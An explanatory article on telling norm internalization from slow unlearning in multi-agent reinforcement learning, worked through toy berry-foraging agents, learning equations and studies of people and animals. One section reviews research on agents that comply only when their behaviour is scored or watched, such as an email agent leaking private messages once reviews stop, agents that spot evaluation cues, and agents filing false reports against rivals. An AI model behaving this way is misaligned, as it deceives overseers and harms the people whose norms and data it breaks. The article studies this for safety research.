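# Telling norm internalization from slow unlearning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

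## How experiments on norms among learning agents are set up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, so each agent's actions affect the rewards available to the others. Researchers use such groups to study norms, which are shared rules about which actions are permitted. An agent that breaks a norm usually receives a penalty, called a sanction. Agents can learn to comply under these conditions, but if they keep complying after the penalties stop, it is harder to tell whether they have internalized the norm or are just slow to unlearn it.

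Suppose a dozen agents forage on a grid for red and blue berries. Red berries give slightly more reward, but the group has a norm against eating them, and an agent that eats one loses more from the others' punishment than it gained. Early in training the agents eat red berries freely and are punished, but later they learn to walk past them. The experimenter then switches off the punishment and changes nothing else. The agents still walk past the red berries, even though eating them is now the better choice.

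The scene is an illustration, not a published result. Its berries come from *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), in which each population of agents had one set of taboos throughout.

### The game and the learner

The usual formal description of such a world is a Markov game. At each moment the game has a state, which includes where every agent stands and which berries are ripe. Each agent observes the state, often only the part near it, and picks an action. The actions, together with chance, determine the next state and a reward for every agent. A reward is a single number, and two agents can receive different rewards from the same event. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and actions.

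The simplest toy example that still contains the problem has one learner that repeatedly faces the same choice. Each time, it eats either a permitted berry, which gives a reward of 4, or a forbidden berry, which gives a reward of 5. While the norm is in force, a sanction subtracts 3 from the reward every time the learner eats the forbidden berry.

| | While sanctions last | After they end |
|---|---|---|
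| Permitted berry | 4 | 4 |
| Forbidden berry | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 |
| Forbidden minus permitted | −2 | +1 |

Violating the norm therefore loses 2 at first and gains 1 later. The later gain from violating is written Δ, so Δ = 1 for the toy agent. The numbers are made up, and the set-up omits a good deal, most importantly that punishers in a real experiment also learn. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) stress in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that enforcing a norm, like complying with it, is a skill that takes training.

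An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each thing it might observe, the policy gives a probability to each available action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy sits in the weights of a neural network, and learning means adjusting those weights. Many agents also keep a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come. In a game that runs over many moments the quantity to predict is

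V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one moment later, and γ a discount factor just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Köster and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 moments away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. A sanction that arrives long after the offence shrinks in the same proportion. The toy agent has none of these complications. Each of its choices stands alone, and the value of a berry is just the reward the agent can expect from eating it.

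After each bite the toy agent compares the reward with its prediction and moves the prediction part of the way toward what it received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Say α is 0.1 and the agent starts with estimates of 4 for the permitted berry and 5 for the forbidden one, which are correct when nobody punishes. Its first punished bite yields 2 instead of the predicted 5, so the estimate for the forbidden berry falls to 4.7. After the fourth such bite the estimate is about 3.97, and the agent now prefers the permitted berry. Further punished bites would lower the estimate toward 2.

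Each adjustment of this kind is a training step, but many published step counts refer to moves in the environment instead. The two counts can differ a lot. In the set-up of Köster and colleagues, a single batch of training data held 16 stretches of play, each 100 moves long. For the toy agent, the two counts are the same because it adjusts after every bite.

Once the agent prefers the permitted berry, any further punished bites come from exploration. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value could settle on a poor one early and never discover its mistake, so designers make it sometimes try other actions. Some agents choose at random in a small fraction of cases, and others receive a bonus during training for keeping their action probabilities spread out. With either method, an agent that has learned to comply usually still has some chance of violating the norm.

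The toy agent so far is model-free. It keeps one number for the forbidden berry, which combines the reward for eating it with the sanction. A model-based agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to predict the result of each action. It could store the berry's reward of 5 and the sanction of 3 separately, and do the subtraction when it chooses. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides learning algorithms into model-based and model-free, then divides model-free methods into value-based and policy-optimization methods. Value-based methods estimate values and derive the policy from them, as the toy agent does. Policy-optimization methods adjust the policy itself, so a toy agent of that type would store a probability of eating the forbidden berry and raise or lower it according to the rewards that follow. Many agents in norm experiments combine the two, using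 one network that outputs both action probabilities and a value estimate.

Researchers can also run a frozen evaluation, in which they fix a policy's weights before testing it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a large test suite that works this way. Agents train in a given environment for as long as their designers like, then meet unfamiliar co-players without retraining. In some tests the trained agents are in the minority, which lets researchers check whether they can pick up the majority's conventions from observation alone.

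*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related procedure to language models. A newcomer joins a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as a ban on using a particular door. For 200 steps, the newcomer watches who gets sanctioned and revises a written belief about the rule. It then enters new episodes with its final belief, which it can no longer revise.

Freezing an agent's weights prevents any further change through training, but its behavior may still change within an episode. Many of these agents have a memory that runs through the episode, so a frozen policy can in principle act differently after several unpunished violations than it did before the first.

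### How a sanction reaches the agent

Li and colleagues write the newcomer's reward as

reward = task reward − λω,

where ω is 1 if the agent has just drawn a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The toy agent fits this form with a task reward of 5 and λ = 3. Sanctions in *NormGym* are automatic. The forbidden move remains physically possible, and the environment penalizes it every time.

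In other experiments, the penalty applies only if another agent chooses to punish. If the other agents punished a forbidden bite with probability p, the toy agent's expected reward from it would be 5 − 3p, which exceeds 4 when p is below one third. Enforcement can therefore fail to deter the agent even when others still punish nearly a third of forbidden bites.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give the more general definition, a "Markov game with sanctions", in which certain events count as sanctions and every player knows which ones. A sanction can subtract reward immediately or make later rewards rarer or slower to arrive. Their experiments combine both. Agents carry a short-range beam, and the first hit freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A first offender therefore mostly loses time it could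 have spent eating. A second hit on a marked agent removes it from play for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points. The mark fades if no further hit comes within 50 steps.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses the most severe penalty of these experiments. Its language-model agents compete for customers, attention or fish. They report one another for breaking the rules, and a reported agent can lose all its later rewards. The agents adapt to feedback in their prompts, and their weights do not change.

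### How researchers measure compliance

Compliance means behavior that conforms to the norm, whatever causes it. Köster and colleagues explicitly define an agent as compliant if it avoids the acts that the group's scheme marks as punishable, and they do not assume that it likes rules. Three kinds of measurement are common.

The most direct measure is the number of violations per episode, which is one full run of the game. In a berry game with a fixed taboo, this is a simple count. When the norm is a written policy, the number is an estimate. Ye and Steinhardt, for example, had a language model judge each agent's conduct. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and the cheaper one tended to miss violations more than flag false ones. Vinitsky and colleagues had no fixed rules to count violations against, because in their setup an act is a transgression only if the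 group has punished similar acts before. They instead measured whether a group settled on one way of cooperating, and how much more likely an agent was to be hit if it deviated.

A low violation count can also be misleading, because an agent that stands still eats no forbidden berries. Li and colleagues therefore count an episode as a success only when the agent completes its whole task without a violation, and they design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The best language model they tested succeeded in 55.3 percent of episodes.

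Researchers also count sanctions per episode, but this count is a poor proxy for violations. It falls when agents behave better, but also when punishers sanction a smaller share of violations. It can rise while punishers are still learning to aim. Agents also use sanctions for other purposes. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, agents could hit a rival to get at its berries, and in Ye and Steinhardt's, some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Once an experimenter disables sanctions, the count is always zero and carries no information about compliance.

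The third measurement is group return, which is the sum of all agents' rewards or, in Agapiou and colleagues' work, the average per agent. It is useful for identifying norms that lose the group more reward than they gain. It is weak evidence of why agents comply, because ending sanctions raises the return of any group that was still incurring penalties, even if no agent changes its behavior.

The violation count is the number to watch in the berry scene after the switch-off, preferably as a share of the times an agent could have eaten either berry.

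### Two explanations for the uneaten berry

Suppose this share is close to zero for the toy agent some time after the sanctions ended. Each permitted berry now gives it 1 less reward than it could have had.

One explanation is slow unlearning. The agent's estimate for the forbidden berry still reflects the period when eating it gave a reward of 2. The reward is now 5, but the agent has eaten too few of these berries since the change to update its estimate fully. If this explanation is right, the agent complies only because its estimate is outdated, and more experience will correct it.

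The other is internalization, in which training has changed what the agent values, so that it would keep to the norm even if it knew that breaking it would earn more reward and go unpunished. The agent's predictions may be up to date, but it passes up the berry's extra point because it now gives breaking the norm a negative value that outweighs that point.

Agents that are only slow to unlearn a norm will stop complying given enough further experience, whereas agents that have internalized it will comply for as long as their values stay the same. The difference matters to anyone who relies on enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt point out that AI agents with different owners increasingly act in shared spaces, such as social media where marketing agents compete for engagement. Whoever runs such a space may be tempted to cut back on monitoring when the agents behave well. This saves money if the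 agents have internalized the norms, but if they are slow unlearners, violations will return after an unknown period.

The number of violations during the period without punishment does not distinguish internalization from slow unlearning. An agent that has internalized the norm should eat hardly any forbidden berries in a thousand unpunished choices. An agent that is slowly unlearning the norm may do the same, depending on how often it explores and how much it adjusts after each bite.

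## What it would mean for a learning agent to have internalized a norm

Internalization is a term from sociology and psychology, and most definitions of it were written for people. Some concern behavior, such as how reliably a person follows a norm when nobody is there to punish violations, while others concern motives. An agent that still avoids the red berries after the punishment stops may have internalized the norm by a behavioral definition but not by a motivational one.

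### Definitions from the study of people

The sociologist Scott (1971) explained internalization through reinforcement, a person's history of rewards and punishments. As Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) summarize his account in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, internalization leads to robust compliance as long as external sanctions never disappear completely. Scott's theory therefore does not predict that compliance will survive experiments that remove sanctions altogether. Andrighetto and colleagues consider this condition mistaken. They point to ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. People in these games are guided by fairness even when nobody observes them.

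Andrighetto and colleagues define internalization as a mental process that takes norms as inputs and produces new terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Before internalization, an agent's goal of complying depends on its belief that violators get punished. Afterwards, it depends only on the belief that the norm exists. An agent could therefore internalize a norm and still drop it after punishment is switched off, if it concluded that the norm no longer existed.

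Andrighetto and colleagues modeled norm internalization in EMIL-I-A, an architecture for simulated agents that store their beliefs and goals explicitly. An EMIL-I-A agent can believe that a norm exists, that it applies to the agent, and that others enforce it. At first the agent weighs the advantages and disadvantages of complying each time it decides. It also tracks the norm's salience, which is how active and important the norm appears to be in the group, from cues such as how many others comply and how often and how severely they punish. High salience makes internalization more likely. So does a calculation that always gives the same answer, like a driver's decision to stop at a red light, because the agent saves time by no longer repeating it. The architecture was tested in a simulation where pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but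 both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some agents start with a norm of cooperation and sanction defectors. Andrighetto and colleagues report satisfactory results for maintaining cooperation, but present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

Because punishment is one of the cues to salience, ending it should make the norm seem less important. In later versions of EMIL-I-A, an agent goes back to calculating whether to comply once salience falls below a threshold. An agent may therefore have internalized the norm even if its compliance fades after punishment ends.

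Economists and evolutionary theorists usually treat an internalized norm as part of the quantity that an agent maximizes. Kelly quotes two such definitions in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. According to Gintis (2003), people enforce such norms partly on themselves, through "internal sanctions" such as guilt and shame. For Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), following an internalized norm "becomes an end in itself". Kelly contrasts this with what he calls an incentivized norm. For example, a driver who loves speed stays under 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket, and speeds up on any stretch of road she knows has no police.

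A formal model by Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, treats material payoffs, personal norms and the disapproval of peers as separate influences on behavior, along with conformity and obedience to authority. A much simpler version, made up here for the toy agent, is

utility = task reward − sanction − w × violation,

where "violation" is 1 if the agent breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The norm weight w is the reward that the agent would give up to keep to the norm. Once sanctions end, an agent that knows the payoffs complies if w is larger than Δ, the gain from violating. In the berry example Δ is 1, so an agent with a norm weight of 3 passes up the forbidden berry. An agent with a norm weight of 0.5 eats it, even though it has internalized the norm to some degree.

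### Where each definition falls in an agent

Psychologists do not agree on what makes people follow norms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews) surveys theories that draw on mechanisms as different as reinforcement learning, shared intentions and mental equipment specialized for norms. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) restate several of these theories in terms of reinforcement learning and ask which variables in a decision-maker a norm might alter. They use "comply" only to describe behavior, without implying any particular psychology.

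A norm could affect a learning agent's reward function, value estimates, policy, or beliefs about sanctions. Andrighetto and colleagues describe an internalized norm as a terminal goal, Gintis describes it in terms of internal sanctions, and Gavrilets and Richerson describe it as an end in itself. All three accounts place the norm in the reward function, because they change what the agent is trying to obtain.

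Scott's robust compliance fits best with the value estimates, which summarize an agent's history of reward and punishment. *Action, outcome, and value* (Cushman, 2013) applies the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to human morality. Through model-free learning, a person can avoid an action because of past experience with it, without predicting its consequences. The toy agent avoids the forbidden berry in the same way.

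A norm can also be encoded only in the policy, as a low probability of taking the forbidden action. The closest human counterpart is Epstein's view, discussed by Andrighetto and colleagues, that internalization means learning not to think about norms. Calcott and Cushman's *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection* tests a similar contrast in people. In one model, social influence temporarily shifts choices without changing the underlying values, while in the other, feedback changes the values. "Value" has a narrower meaning for programs, where a change in value estimates is only a change in predictions of reward.

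Finally, an agent may comply because it expects punishment. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) separates learning what a norm requires from having a motive to obey it. Agents that are not themselves averse to violating a norm may still comply if they expect others to punish them. A sanction gives such an agent both evidence that the norm exists and a reason to follow it. Kelly's driver is an example of this kind of compliance, which none of the definitions above would count as internalization.

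The table gives the prediction for each case, assuming that the norm sits in only one part of the agent and that nothing else rewards compliance. The predictions illustrate the definitions and are not experimental results.

| Where the norm sits | Just after sanctions end | Long after, with continued learning | When the gain from violating rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function, with w above Δ | Complies | Still complies, unless w changes | Complies until the gain exceeds w |
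| Value estimates | Complies | Violates, once enough unpunished violations have corrected the estimates | Complies until it has tried the more rewarding action often enough |
| Policy | Complies | Violates, once training has raised the probability of the forbidden action | Complies at first, then changes faster because each violation earns more |
| Beliefs about sanctions | Complies until it learns that sanctions have ended | Violates, if it has learned this | Violates once the gain exceeds the sanction it expects |

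Compliance just after sanctions are switched off is compatible with every row. Raising the gain from violating is more informative, but it cannot separate an internalized norm from a belief in sanctions. If the experimenter raises the reward for the forbidden berry from 5 to 8, an agent with a norm weight of 3 values eating it at 8 − 3 = 5, which beats the permitted berry's 4. An agent with no norm weight that still expects a sanction of 3 gets the same value and also eats it. If the reward is 6, both refuse. To separate them, the experimenter has to convince the agents that nobody will punish them any more, which removes the expected sanction but leaves the norm weight in place.

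The toy agent would not respond to either change at first. Its estimate for the forbidden berry could be as low as 2, and it can learn about the higher reward only by eating the berry. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need four bites of the berry worth 8 before its estimate passed 4.

### Why a standard agent cannot internalize in the strict sense

Internalization in the strict sense requires training to change what the agent values. This cannot happen in many of the agents used in norm experiments, because the designer writes their reward function and training never alters it. Training changes their value estimates and policy and, in model-based agents, their model of the environment.

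The norm enters the toy agent's reward function only through the sanction. Once the sanction is disabled, the reward for violating is 1 higher than for complying, however often the agent has been punished before. Its norm weight starts at zero, and the learning rule cannot raise it. If the agent still complies, it is making a mistake by the standard of its own reward function, and the explanation must be something other than internalization, such as outdated estimates or a false belief that punishment continues.

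This argument equates what an agent values with its reward function. That is safe for the toy agent, which has nothing else that could count as a value. A large neural network might develop something internal that works like a goal and differs from the reward that trained it. Anyone who claims that such a network has internalized a norm would have to say what that internal goal is and how to detect it, because knowing the reward function would no longer be enough.

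A designer can also add an intrinsic reward, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a reward signal that can depend on the agent's internal representations and model as well as on events in the environment. An intrinsic penalty for breaking the norm would give the agent a positive norm weight. But if the designer writes the whole penalty in advance, the agent has the norm from the start rather than acquiring it through training.

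The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues lie in between. Each one learns a classifier that predicts which behavior the group will disapprove of, and it receives a built-in reward for disapproving of that behavior too. The form of this reward is fixed, but what it rewards depends on what the agent has learned about its group. The reward applies only to punishing others, though. The agents learn to comply to avoid disapproval, so if sanctions stopped working, they would have no built-in reward for continuing to comply.

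In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built an agent that learns an intrinsic reward for the behavior itself. It moves around a small grid, where each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. A standard agent then quickly stops reaching the square. The modified agent has trained a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it now uses those predictions as its reward. It keeps reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed.

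The modified agent takes a small penalty for each step to reach a square that no longer earns it any outside reward. It therefore has a positive norm weight, if one treats "go to the green square" as a norm. The test was mild because the step penalties were few and small. The caregiver also used rewards to teach a goal, whereas sanction experiments use penalties to teach a prohibition. This difference may partly explain why the standard agent unlearned so quickly. It discovered that the reward was gone each time it reached the square, while an agent that avoids a forbidden berry has no such chance to discover that the penalty is gone.

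The result also depends on the decision to train the second network only on rewards that the agent collected while the caregiver was present. If the network kept training on the zero rewards that followed, its predictions would presumably fall and the behavior would fade with them. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops, earning increasing internal reward while reaching fewer goals. An agent can thus acquire a lasting value that differs from what its caregiver was trying to teach.

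### Is a long-lasting habit enough?

An agent that keeps to a norm for a million choices after the last sanction has arguably internalized it, even if it has only failed to unlearn it. The literature on people gives this view some support. Andrighetto and colleagues quote an older definition on which a norm is internalized when its "maintenance has become independent of external outcomes". They also count an automatic response, such as a driver's movements at a red light, as one form of internalization. Kelly describes internalized norms as acting on behavior directly, without practical reasoning, which is also how the toy agent's low estimate for the forbidden berry works.

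Under a behavioral definition, the toy agent counts as having internalized the norm for a while, though how long depends on the test. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eating the forbidden berry at each choice, it has about a 90 percent chance of making 100 choices without a violation. Over 100,000 choices, it would eat at least 100 or so forbidden berries, and eating them would correct its estimate. The same agent would pass the short test and fail the long one, so a behavioral definition can't be applied without a stated time limit.

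On a value-based definition, the agent never counts as having internalized the norm, even during the first 100 choices. Its estimate is a prediction of reward that has been wrong since the sanctions ended. A norm weight is not a prediction, so reward from forbidden berries cannot show it to be wrong. Andrighetto and colleagues raise a related difficulty for Epstein's view. If internalization were only habit, it would be hard to explain how a driver can override the habit of stopping at a red light when a police officer waves her on, or how acting from duty differs from acting out of routine.

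Lasting compliance is enough to establish internalization if that is how the term is defined, but if internalization means a change in values, compliance is only evidence of it, and the experimenter still has to rule out slow unlearning. Researchers have tools for this, such as outcome devaluation, which tests whether behavior changes as soon as its outcome loses value, and estimating the norm weight using a simulated learner that has no such weight.

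For some practical purposes, a habit is good enough. Someone who deploys agents with frozen weights, in a setting where the payoffs and everything the agents observe stay the same, can rely on the trained behavior without knowing what caused it. This is no longer safe if the agents continue to learn, if they can find out that nobody punishes violations, or if violations begin to yield larger gains.

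Other researchers look for internalization inside the agent. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies the sociology of Talcott Parsons to societies of AI agents, names causal mediation as a criterion of genuine internalization. This generally means that an internal representation of the norm must help cause the agent's compliance. The paper adds behavioral signs, such as resisting an attacker's instructions when they contradict the norm. Causal mediation alone would not rule out habits, because the toy agent's outdated estimate also causes its compliance. An inspector would still need to know whether the internal cause is a value or a prediction.

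*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) rejects the reward-based framework that makes the distinction between a deep habit and a value clear. It models people on large language models, without a numerical reward. People act by completing patterns, in effect answering what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Norms that people cannot put into words are stored in long-term memory through experience, and preferences form in the same process. If the theory is right, people have no separate reward function that could contain a norm, and the distinction between a deep habit and a value is much less clear for them, though it remains as clear as before for a program with a reward function that someone wrote down.

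### Can scored behavior show that compliance is unconditional?

An agent might also comply only when it thinks its behavior will affect its future through a training update, an evaluation verdict or a deployment decision. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) call behavior with such consequences "scored". They argue that training data cannot distinguish a policy that complies in every episode from one that complies whenever it estimates that the episode is scored and otherwise pursues its task without regard to the norm. Their example of the second policy is an email agent that never forwards private messages while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the reviews stop.

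If both policies behave identically in every scored episode, any training objective computed from those episodes gives them the same value and updates them in the same way. The data therefore cannot determine which policy training produces. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The argument also applies to hidden tests, because an episode is scored once its record has consequences, even if it looked private to the agent.

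The reasoning is valid, and Baum and colleagues call its proof a matter of following the definitions. It matters in practice only if deployed agents spend some time unscored and can tell scored from unscored episodes better than chance. Beating chance is not enough to keep violations undetected, though. A conditional policy that often guessed wrong would violate the norm in scored episodes, and training could then correct it. To go undetected, it would have to limit its violations to episodes it could recognize as unscored with near certainty. How far the two policies can differ therefore depends on how reliably the cues distinguish scored from unscored episodes.

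*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, strengthens the argument by distinguishing episodes that are scored from episodes in which a violation would be noticed. In some scored episodes, an agent can complete the task only by breaking the norm, and the scorer misses the violation. The conditional policy then earns the task reward and the always-compliant policy does not, so training favors the conditional policy. *Norms at a Price* had left the choice between the two policies to inductive bias. How strongly training favors the conditional policy depends on how often such episodes occur and how much reward they give, which are empirical questions. *NormGym*, for example, has no such episodes, because its environment penalizes every violation during training.

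*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* also claims that reward can only teach an agent to weigh a norm against gain, so a large enough gain can outweigh the norm even when somebody is watching. The paper calls for some norms to exclude the gain from consideration altogether. The norm weight w does not do this, since an agent with a norm weight of 3 refuses a gain of 1 and accepts a gain of 4, whether or not anyone punishes it. That agent has internalized the norm in the strict sense but does not meet the paper's standard. An experimenter can show that an agent fails this standard by raising the gain until the agent accepts, but can't show that an agent meets it, because one that refuses the largest gain on offer might accept a larger one.

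The argument has less force against experiments on small agents. In the berry scene, the agents receive no signal that an experimenter is recording them, so their policies cannot depend on being recorded. They can see whether other agents are close enough to punish them, and may learn to eat red berries only when no other agent is near. But the experimenter can record bites that go unpunished, and compare bites near other agents with bites far from them.

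Changing the payoffs produces behavior absent from the training data, and two policies that matched during training may then differ. The follow-up accepts this in part. It agrees that a model reveals conditional compliance if it violates a norm when it believes itself unobserved, but it counts compliance in the model's favor only if the model could not have recognized the test. That condition is easy to meet for a berry-eating agent and much harder for agents built on large language models, which may notice signs of an evaluation.

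Researchers can also inspect the agent, though Baum and colleagues have two reservations about doing this for large networks. First, researchers often check their tools for reading a network against its observed behavior, so the tools inherit the original problem. Second, if researchers instead check the tools on networks deliberately trained to comply conditionally, they have to assume that these resemble networks that became conditional unintentionally. Neither reservation applies when the reward function is written in the program, or when the learned reward sits in a separate network, as in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent.

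The follow-up also answers the objection that this is ordinary distribution shift, where a system meets situations unlike those in training. The usual remedy is to collect data from the new situations, but the follow-up argues that this is impossible for unnoticed violations, because recording a violation means noticing it. It adds that random audits would make it harder for an agent to tell when it can safely violate the norm, but the agent would still treat the norm as a penalty to weigh against the benefits of violating it. The argument about recording holds for an agent that can detect being recorded. But if an agent responds only to punishment, an experimenter can record its violations without changing anything it reacts to.

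Baum and colleagues conclude that where a norm must hold without exception, developers should stop aiming for deeper internalization and instead make violations impossible. They accept that norms that need case-by-case judgment, such as those against some forms of manipulation, may still have to rely on something like a disposition in the agent. In the berry world, their remedy would mean blocking the bite. Every agent would then comply whatever its norm weight, so the weight could not be inferred from its behavior.

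## Why sanction-trained compliance fades slowly

An agent with a norm weight of zero should eventually return to the red berries if it keeps learning after the sanctions stop, but this can take a hundred thousand training steps even when the agent has only two options. Two versions of the toy agent are simple enough to solve on paper. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

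### An agent that adjusts its probabilities

Take a toy agent that stores a preference instead of estimates of reward. A single adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p that it eats the forbidden berry:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

This is the softmax rule for two actions. At θ = 0 the agent picks each berry half the time, and at θ = −4.6 it picks the forbidden one about once in a hundred choices.

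Once the sanctions have ended, the agent's average reward per choice is 4 + Δp, where Δ is the gain from violating. Policy-gradient learning moves θ in the direction that raises this average, by an amount proportional to how steeply the average rises. Since p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), one update changes θ by ηΔp(1 − p), where η is the step size. To get the change in p, multiply by p(1 − p) again. If the updates are small enough to treat as a continuous flow, this gives

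dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)²,

where t counts updates. When p is small, its square is tiny. With η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and p = 0.01, the first update raises p by about one millionth.

The time the agent takes to get from its starting violation rate ε to one half follows by integration:

T = [1/ε − 1/(1 − ε) + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)] / (ηΔ).

| Starting violation rate ε | Updates until p reaches one half | Forbidden berries eaten on the way, at one choice per update |
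|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,300 | about 310 |
| 0.01 | about 10,800 | about 560 |
| 0.001 | about 101,000 | about 790 |

For small ε the 1/ε term is much larger than the others, so an agent that starts out violating the norm a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to lose its compliance. Most of that time passes while violations are still rare. An agent that starts at 1 percent takes nearly half of its 10,800 updates to reach 2 percent.

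These exact updates use the true average payoffs. A real agent sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, so it follows this course on average, with a good deal of noise. Almost all of its progress comes from violations. If it compares each reward with its current average, then at p = 0.01 about 99 percent of the expected movement in θ comes from the 1 percent of choices in which it eats the forbidden berry. This is why the last column of the table grows so little. An agent that starts at 0.001 needs only about 40 percent more violations than one that starts at 0.01, but it needs more than nine times as many updates because nearly all of them involve no violation.

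Even with the same payoffs and agent history, the times depend on how the programmer writes the policy. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give each action its own score. The score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the agent's average. If the toy agent uses two such scores, the difference between them changes twice as fast as the single θ did, and the times for 0.01 and 0.001 drop to about 5,400 and 50,600 updates.

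### An agent that estimates rewards

The original toy agent is a Q-learner, and its reward estimates are Q-values. Suppose the sanctions lasted long enough to lower its Q-value for the forbidden berry to 2. The berry now yields 5, and the agent will prefer it once that Q-value passes 4.

With a learning rate of 0.1, each unpunished bite removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate after n bites is 5 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 3.95 after ten bites and 4.06 after eleven, so the agent needs eleven unpunished violations before it prefers the forbidden berry. If it chooses at random 5 percent of the time, it tries the forbidden berry in 2.5 percent of its choices, and eleven violations take about 440 choices on average. After that it eats the forbidden berry 97.5 percent of the time. If it never explores, it complies permanently, even though its norm weight is zero.

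How long compliance lasts also depends on how many times the agent was punished. If the sanctions had ended after only four punished bites, with the estimate at 3.97, one unpunished bite would have raised it to 4.07 and ended the agent's compliance. Each further punished bite during exploration lowered the estimate and made it slower to reverse, although the agent's ordinary choices looked the same throughout.

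### No evidence that the penalty has gone

Both agents lose compliance slowly because they rarely violate the norm. The permitted berry is worth 4 whether or not anyone still punishes the forbidden one, so an agent that learns from experience can discover that punishment has ended only by committing a violation, which it has learned to avoid. The exact-gradient agent's updates use the true payoffs, but they weight each action by how often the agent takes it, so the agent behaves like the average of many agents that have to find out for themselves.

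Students of human learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that apparent risk aversion and resistance to change in people and organizations can arise without the traits usually used to explain them, such as a dislike of uncertainty. Any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, because it stops trying them before further trials can correct the estimate. Likewise, an agent's history of choices can make it keep complying with a norm it has not internalized.

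Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* generalizes the theory to learners that choose an option less often when they think it inferior, without giving it up completely. Such a learner corrects an underestimate more slowly than an overestimate, because it tries the underestimated option less and gathers less evidence about it. The toy agent that tries the forbidden berry in 2.5 percent of its choices is a learner of this kind.

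Denrell and March find that slower adaptation reduces the bias. This seems to contradict the toy agent, which at a learning rate of 0.01 needs 110 unpunished bites to reverse its preference, ten times as many as before. The two cases differ in where the low estimate came from. In the hot stove effect, a learner can reject a good option after a few unlucky tries, and a slow learner overreacts less to bad luck. In the berry world, the punishment was real and, in this example, lasted long enough for even a slow learner to reach an estimate of 2. After that, slow learning only delays the correction. If the sanctions had been brief, the slow learner might never have stopped eating the forbidden berry.

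Animals show the same pattern. In 1953 the psychologists Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a strong electric shock. After the experimenters turned the shock off, dogs went on jumping, in some cases for hundreds of trials. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether or not the shock is on, so it cannot detect the change while it keeps jumping in time.

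The dogs, however, had learned to perform a response, whereas a berry agent learns to leave red berries alone. Solomon (1964) drew this distinction with rats. In passive avoidance, a rat avoids shock by staying out of an alley and can do anything else. In active avoidance, it has to make a particular response. Solomon complained that most reviews emphasized active avoidance and ignored passive avoidance, which more closely resembles a taboo on red berries. In both cases, the animal gets no shocks once it has learned, so it does not find out from later experience whether the danger remains.

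The dogs may also have jumped for relief from fear. On one influential theory, they came to fear the warning signal, and jumping relieved that fear, so each jump was rewarded even with the shock turned off. The theory has trouble explaining why the dogs jumped hundreds of times, because the fear should fade when shocks no longer follow. But because relief remains a possible motive, the dogs' persistence is weaker evidence for the missing-information account than the toy agent's. The permitted berry gives the toy agent no relief, and in its case the account follows from the arithmetic.

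### How other actions can deepen the trap

With only two actions, the probability of violating always rises after the sanctions end, however slowly. With three or more, it can fall at first. Suppose the toy agent can also pick a rotten berry worth 0. When the sanctions end, it eats the permitted berry 94 percent of the time, the rotten one 5 percent and the forbidden one 1 percent. Its average reward is 3.81, so the permitted berry has an advantage of 0.19 and the forbidden berry has an advantage of 1.19. Under Mei and Osband's rule, each advantage is multiplied by the action's probability, so the permitted berry's score rises at a rate of about 0.18 and the forbidden berry's at about 0.012. Because the forbidden berry's score rises 15 times more slowly, the probability of eating it falls, even though it is worth more.

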